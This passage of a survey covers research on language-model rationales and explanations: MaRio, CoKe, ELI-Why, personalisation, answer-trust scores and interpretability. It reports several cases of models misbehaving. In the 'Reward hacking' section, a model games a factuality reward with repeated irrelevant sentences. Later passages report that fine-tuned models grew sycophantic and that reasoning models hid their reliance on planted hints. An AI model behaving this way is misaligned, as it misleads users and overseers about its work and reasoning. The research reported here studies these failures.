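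They tested MaRio on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, QuaRel, NumerSense and QASC. QuaRel questions involve comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is smoother. NumerSense questions are sentences with a missing number, and QASC consists of science questions with eight options. The table compares the baseline with the better version of MaRio, which was the additive one on StrategyQA and the classic one on the other four. The last column gives the percentage of questions for which most raters preferred only MaRio's rationale.

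| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Plausibility | Consistency | Preferred MaRio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.64 → 65.07 | 0.33 → 0.39 | −0.02 → 0.04 | 83.15 |
| QuaRel | 76.99 → 79.89 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 75.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65 → 66.06 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 71.49 |
| NumerSense | 46.23 → 55.28 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 67.44 |
| QASC | 58.64 → 60.15 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 66.6 |

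Diversity had little room to rise, because the baseline already scored at least 0.95 on every dataset.

The large accuracy gain on StrategyQA partly reflects a weak baseline. In the 2023 experiment, T5-Large had scored 67.03% on the same test questions when it was trained on human-written rationales and gave its answer before the rationale. MaRio came close to GPT-3 on QuaRel, where GPT-3 scored 83.33%, but was far behind on OpenBookQA (66.06% against 85.94%).

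It is also unclear how much combining rewards helped. When Ramnath and colleagues averaged the four measures on a common scale, training on plausibility alone scored slightly higher than MaRio on QuaRel (78.66 against 78.35). On OpenBookQA, training on consistency alone did about as well as MaRio. However, MaRio improved more of the qualities together, whereas training on a single reward sometimes made other qualities worse.

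Human preference is the strongest evidence that the rationales improved. In one QuaRel question, a bus is going 40 mph faster than a bicycle, and the task is to decide whether the bicycle will cover more or less distance in an hour. The baseline's rationale had the bicycle going faster, while MaRio's correctly had the bus going faster and the bicycle covering less distance.

Raters also preferred MaRio's rationales to those of a model trained only on its own outputs that reached the right answer. On OpenBookQA, they preferred MaRio's on 69.65% of the questions and the other model's on 22.88%, though the two models were almost equally accurate (66.06% and 65.86%). Selecting for correct answers was evidently not enough to produce the rationales people liked best.

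But these raters, like those in the study by Sun and colleagues, knew the correct answer, so their preferences don't measure human utility. Some of MaRio's rationales do little more than state the answer. For a NumerSense question about the largest number of legs people have, MaRio wrote "People have two legs" and the baseline wrote "People have four legs", so raters who preferred MaRio's rationale were choosing a correct statement over an incorrect one. Ramnath and colleagues left measuring human utility to future work, although the before-and-after test already existed for the same StrategyQA questions.

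### Reward hacking

StrategyQA questions often depend on historical facts, which VERA's commonsense scores don't cover, so Ramnath and colleagues tried adding a reward for factual accuracy. A dedicated fact-checking system was too slow to score new rationales throughout training because it needed a web request for every score. They instead asked a larger language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whether each rationale was factually correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

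T5-Large then began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." This is true but has nothing to do with swimming. The repetition is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

The diversity reward penalises this kind of repetition. Ignoring punctuation, the snow leopard rationale has 6 different two-word sequences out of 11, 6 three-word sequences out of 10 and 6 four-word sequences out of 9, so its diversity is about 0.22. But when the researchers added this reward, the model began to leave its rationales unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to suffer hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia as a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat. The definition isn't repetitive, but it doesn't mention how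 hot Venus is.

Neither of these rewards measured whether the rationale addressed the question. Ramnath and colleagues give examples of the failures but don't report how common they were. They found similar repetition in a larger model without this training. They recommend reading the rationales as well as checking the scores.

### CoKe: keywords before sentences

Fluent explanations caused a different problem in judging stories. In *COKE*, a project done mostly at Amazon, Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how readers would rate one aspect of a story, such as its ending or humour. Readers disagree widely on such ratings. Agreement was highest for "heartwarming", at only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

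A common approach is to have a model write an explanation and then base the rating on it. Joshi and colleagues argue that the wording of the explanation can distort the rating. In their data, "I" was twice as common in positive explanations as in negative ones (1.8% of words against 0.9%), while "It" was more common in negative ones. If every vampire story in the training data had pleased its readers, the model might follow that pattern and begin its explanation of a dull one with "I", continue with "love" because that is a likely next word, and then give the story a high rating.

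CoKe ("chain of keywords") is designed to avoid this. A program extracts keywords from human-written explanations and removes those that express sentiment. One model learns to write such keywords for a new story, followed by an ordinary explanation. A second model reads the story and the keywords, but not the explanation, and predicts a rating. The system repeats this with many keyword lists and averages the ratings, to imitate a group of readers who notice different things.

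The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with readers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the rating model reads | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Story only | 0.272 |
| Story and explanation | 0.204 |
| Explanation only | 0.191 |
| Story and keywords | 0.280 |
| Story and keywords, with a larger keyword model and 100 lists instead of 10 | 0.314 |

Adding explanations made the predictions worse, and once the rating model had an explanation, removing the story made little further difference. The model apparently relied on the explanation and neglected the story. Joshi and colleagues also tried rewarding explanations for resembling human-written ones. In a version with one explanation per story, this lowered the correlation from 0.090 to 0.078.

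Keywords removed the harm but added little by themselves, scoring 0.280 against 0.272 for the story alone. Most of the remaining gain came from averaging over more keyword lists. The full system slightly beat the 0.304 that Joshi and colleagues report for human performance, but that figure comes from using one reader's rating to predict another's, and an average of many predictions has an advantage over a single opinion. GPT-4, which was not trained on these readers' ratings, reached only 0.109. The model that read only the story also beat GPT-4 easily, so most of CoKe's lead over GPT-4 probably comes from learning these readers' tastes. The experiments mostly date from before 2024 and include no reasoning models.

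Joshi and colleagues call the keywords faithful because the rating model takes them as input, although that doesn't show how much the model relies on them. The explanation has a weaker claim to faithfulness, even if users find it convincing, because the rating model doesn't take it as input.

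## Explanations for different readers, and for judging whether a model is right (2025–2026)

In the 2023 experiment, everyone who answered a given question read the same rationale from each model. Joshi told Hsu in 2024 that a useful answer should depend on who is asking. ChatGPT might answer "Why is the sky blue?" with five pages of physics. That might suit someone with a doctorate in the subject, but not a ten-year-old or an adult who last studied physics ten years ago.

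*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can adjust their explanations to a reader's education. If the question is why the sky is blue, for example, a reader with a high-school education may be satisfied to learn that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate may want to know that the scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, so that blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about six times as strongly as red light at 700.

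### ELI-Why: one question, three readers

The researchers gave GPT-4 examples from a list of 50 "why" questions, such as "Why are manhole covers round?", and had it write about 30,700 more. They removed duplicates and invalid questions by hand, then dropped those that lay workers considered too specialised to answer. This left 13,392 questions, a little under half of them about science and technology.

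Four models then explained each answer for adults at three levels of education: elementary school, high school and graduate school. Each prompt described the reader. The graduate prompt described someone with a PhD in the field who might use the explanation to teach a class.

In the first study, raters took the role of an educator and chose the level that each of GPT-4's explanations suited, without knowing the intended level. Three raters judged each explanation, and the explanations covered 400 questions at all three levels. The majority choice matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Raters placed most of the explanations at high-school level. GPT-4's graduate explanation of sweating mentioned the hypothalamus and homeostasis, but raters thought a high-school student could follow it. Its high-school explanation of why the brain is folded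 used the terms "sulci" and "gyri", and raters placed it at graduate level.

For comparison, the researchers collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and 79% of these matched. The difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison favours the web explanations. Two of the researchers searched for each explanation separately and kept the more plausible result. They took elementary explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple answers, and graduate ones from journals and research papers, so raters could have inferred the level from the style of the source. GPT-4 generated each explanation only once, with instructions to leave out ornamental words. The 79% still shows that raters can recognise the three levels when the texts differ clearly.

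Raters found some of GPT-4's high-school and graduate explanations elementary. These explanations tended to answer questions that resembled those on the Reddit forum. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 oversimplifies because it has usually seen such questions with simple answers. The raters may have made the same association, since a question about why chocolate melts can sound elementary regardless of the answer.

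### Readability scores

The researchers also measured the explanations for the whole dataset with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means an easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 · (words per sentence) − 84.6 · (syllables per word)

| Average score | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
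| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (8 billion) | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

A score of 50 to 60 is usually taken to suit the last years of high school, and 30 to 50 to suit college. A text for ten-year-olds should score about 90. None of the models' explanations scored close to 90, and GPT-4's elementary explanations were on average at high-school level.

GPT-4 adjusted the length of its words much more than the length of its sentences. Its sentences averaged 18.4 words for elementary readers and 20.0 for graduates. That difference accounts for less than 2 of the 19 points between the two scores, and longer words account for the rest.

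Joshi and colleagues conclude that explanations for different readers remain indistinguishable in grade level. This is true of the DeepSeek model but too strong for the other three, whose average scores fall steadily from one level to the next. Their scores overlap because explanations within a level vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 to 17 points. The overlap matters less at the top of the scale than at the bottom, because a graduate needs more advanced ideas, which a writer can often express in short words.

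### Do readers learn anything new?

An explanation can suit a reader's level and still be of no use to that reader. In the second study, Joshi and colleagues therefore recruited adults with elementary, high-school and graduate education, the last group split between physics and psychology. Five people from each group considered each of 40 questions, starting with one of the three explanations at random:

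1. The reader said whether the explanation introduced a new concept. If it didn't, the reader moved on to a harder explanation.
2. If it did, the reader said whether the concept connected with something already familiar. If so, the explanation counted as informative. If not, the reader moved on to an easier one.

GPT-4 did worst with graduates. For physics graduates, its explanations were both informative and at the reader's level only 19% of the time. Averaged over all groups, explanations from the web were informative about a fifth more often than GPT-4's.

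The figure for physicists is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that laypeople couldn't answer, so a physicist would already know many of the answers. But graduates found the web explanations informative more often, so there was something new to tell them. The procedure also understates how often the matching explanation would have worked, because it stops at the first informative one. A physicist who happened to start with the high-school version and learned something from it counted as unmatched, even if the graduate version would have been informative too.

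Education is also only a rough measure of what a reader knows. The "physics" group was open to anyone with a graduate degree in the natural sciences, including biologists. People in the elementary group had no formal qualifications but had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks on the recruitment site, and some may have known far more than their schooling suggests. Readers also only reported whether they had learned something. Unlike in the before-and-after test of 2023, nobody had to answer a question correctly, so a reader who misunderstood a new concept would still count as having learned it.

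The second study used only the GPT-4 explanations that raters had already judged to fit their level, so a typical GPT-4 explanation might have done worse.

### Personalised answers from later models

The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from June 2023. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 computer scientists who used a research assistant built on newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The assistant infers a profile of its user from papers the user selects, suggests ways to adapt a report to that profile, and then writes the report. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their complaints about the profiles included wrong technical terms and claims about all of a person's work that applied to only a few papers. Their most common complaint about the reports was vagueness.

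These interviews included no version without personalisation, so the 73% doesn't show how much personalisation helped. In a pilot, all five participants preferred the personalised reports to generic ones, but they liked personalised and generic suggestions about equally often (around 60%). An automated judge, given the profiles of simulated users, had picked the personalised suggestions more than 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues also asked four models to predict which outputs the 21 participants would like. None did better than always guessing the more common verdict.

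A much larger experiment found only a small benefit from tailoring a model to individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries, who had all rated models' answers two years earlier, compared versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. They preferred versions fine-tuned on those ratings to the original model and to one given a description of the user in its prompt. But fine-tuning on each person's own ratings added little to fine-tuning on everyone's.

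Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and participants rated them higher for it. This is another reason not to treat preference, the strongest evidence for MaRio, as proof that an explanation helps. Neither study measured learning, so it is still unknown whether current models would do better on ELI-Why.

Joshi worked with researchers at Apple on using rationales to supply the information about a person that personalisation requires. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes PB&J, a method that gives a model a person's demographic details and eight of their opinions or film ratings. The model writes a likely reason for each opinion or rating, sometimes following a psychological theory such as the Big Five personality traits. Adding these reasons helped models predict the person's other answers,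 although the reasons may be false. For example, when one man said he was dissatisfied with his job, GPT-4 wrote him a career history that began in manual labour and led to social work. For *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) instead asked 858 US residents to explain nine of their own opinions. These explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting their other opinions from 45.15% to 48.12%, while model-written ones raised it to 46.30%. When the model had to predict opinions on different topics, people's own explanations added only 0.4 points, perhaps partly because the model then received three explanations per person instead of nine.

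### Believing without Seeing: when to trust an answer

Sometimes a reader mainly needs to know whether to believe the model. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which Joshi coauthored, considers people who can't see the picture that a model is answering questions about, such as blind users. In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photo shows. It answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation sounds convincing, but it is wrong about the shadows and leaves out the time on the clock.

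The researchers proposed two scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Visual fidelity** is the share of the visual details in the explanation that a second model can confirm. GPT-4o turns the details into yes/no questions and answers them from the picture.
- **Contrastiveness** measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. GPT-4o first masks any mention of the answer options. Another model then estimates how likely it is that the remaining text supports each option. The score is the figure for the chosen answer divided by the total for all the options.

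In the example, half of the details check out, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The text supports "noon" at 0.98, "afternoon" at 0.72, and "morning" at 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71, or about 0.57. The product of the two scores is 0.29, low enough to warn a reader.

Across three models and three sets of questions, this product averaged 0.161 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. For the best older score that He and colleagues tested, the gap was 0.100. The product did poorly on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, partly because the official answers are too narrow. For example, GPT-4o's answer "downtown Toronto" counted as wrong because the accepted answers were phrases such as "tall buildings".

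In the user study, people who could not see the picture judged whether LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, had answered correctly. The main results come from 100 multiple-choice questions, with 30 participants in each condition. Those who saw the product of the two scores along with the explanation were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the explanation. They made fewer errors of both kinds, accepting fewer wrong answers (a drop of 15.4 points) and rejecting fewer correct ones (a drop of 5.3 points).

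The participants responded to the number and paid little attention to what it measured. When the researchers showed the same scores under the generic label "AI confidence", the results were nearly identical.

There are reasons for caution about the 11.1-point figure. It leaves out "unsure" responses, and the researchers chose the questions so that LLaVA was wrong on half of them, though it was right on about 70% of the larger set. GPT-4o, which checked the pictures, answered 91% of that set correctly, so a user with access to GPT-4o could have asked it the question instead. However, smaller models did the checking about as well as GPT-4o.

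On these questions, the probability that LLaVA assigned to its own answer matched its accuracy more closely than the new scores did, but on a harder set that probability was much less reliable than the product of the new scores. LLaVA's probability might have helped people as much as the new scores did, but the user study compared those scores only with no score and with random numbers. He and colleagues leave testing with blind and low-vision users to future work.

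### What explanations show about the model

A high score for visual fidelity doesn't mean an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. For two of the three sets of questions, He and colleagues had the model answer first, then asked for its reasoning. This doesn't guarantee that the rationale reflects the model's own line of thought, although they write that it does, because a model that had guessed "noon" could still produce a good argument for it.

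Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be unfaithful too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y, and then whether Y was bigger than X. Some models consistently gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The two results for Claude are compatible, because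 a model may rarely contradict itself on plain questions and still fail to mention an influence such as a hint. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation directly. In the position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues, including Joshi, argue that this could show whether a model gets its answers for sound reasons, which a test score can't show. They say this requires claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

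In one of their examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose the doctor's gender. It chooses the masculine "el", and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model makes this choice. They might claim that the neuron responds to doctors, which would mean the model assumes doctors are men.

- The claim is **falsifiable** if an experiment could prove it wrong, for example by changing the neuron's activity and checking whether the translation changes as expected.
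- It is **reproducible** if it holds across repeated runs and on different data. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may respond to "male" instead, which would not be a bias.
- It is **predictive** if it says what the model will do in new cases. The two interpretations imply different results for a female doctor or a male nurse, so such cases can settle which one is right.

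Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many candidate concepts | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have defined | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
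| Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect information in a model's internal states | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the concepts they find depend on the data. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat data to find a feature linked to a model's refusals, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

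Lee and colleagues rated the methods by their own judgement, and they ran no new experiments and give no scoring procedure. A method can also be useful without meeting their standards. For example, attention weights fail all three, but the penalty based on them in ER-Test improved accuracy on unfamiliar data.
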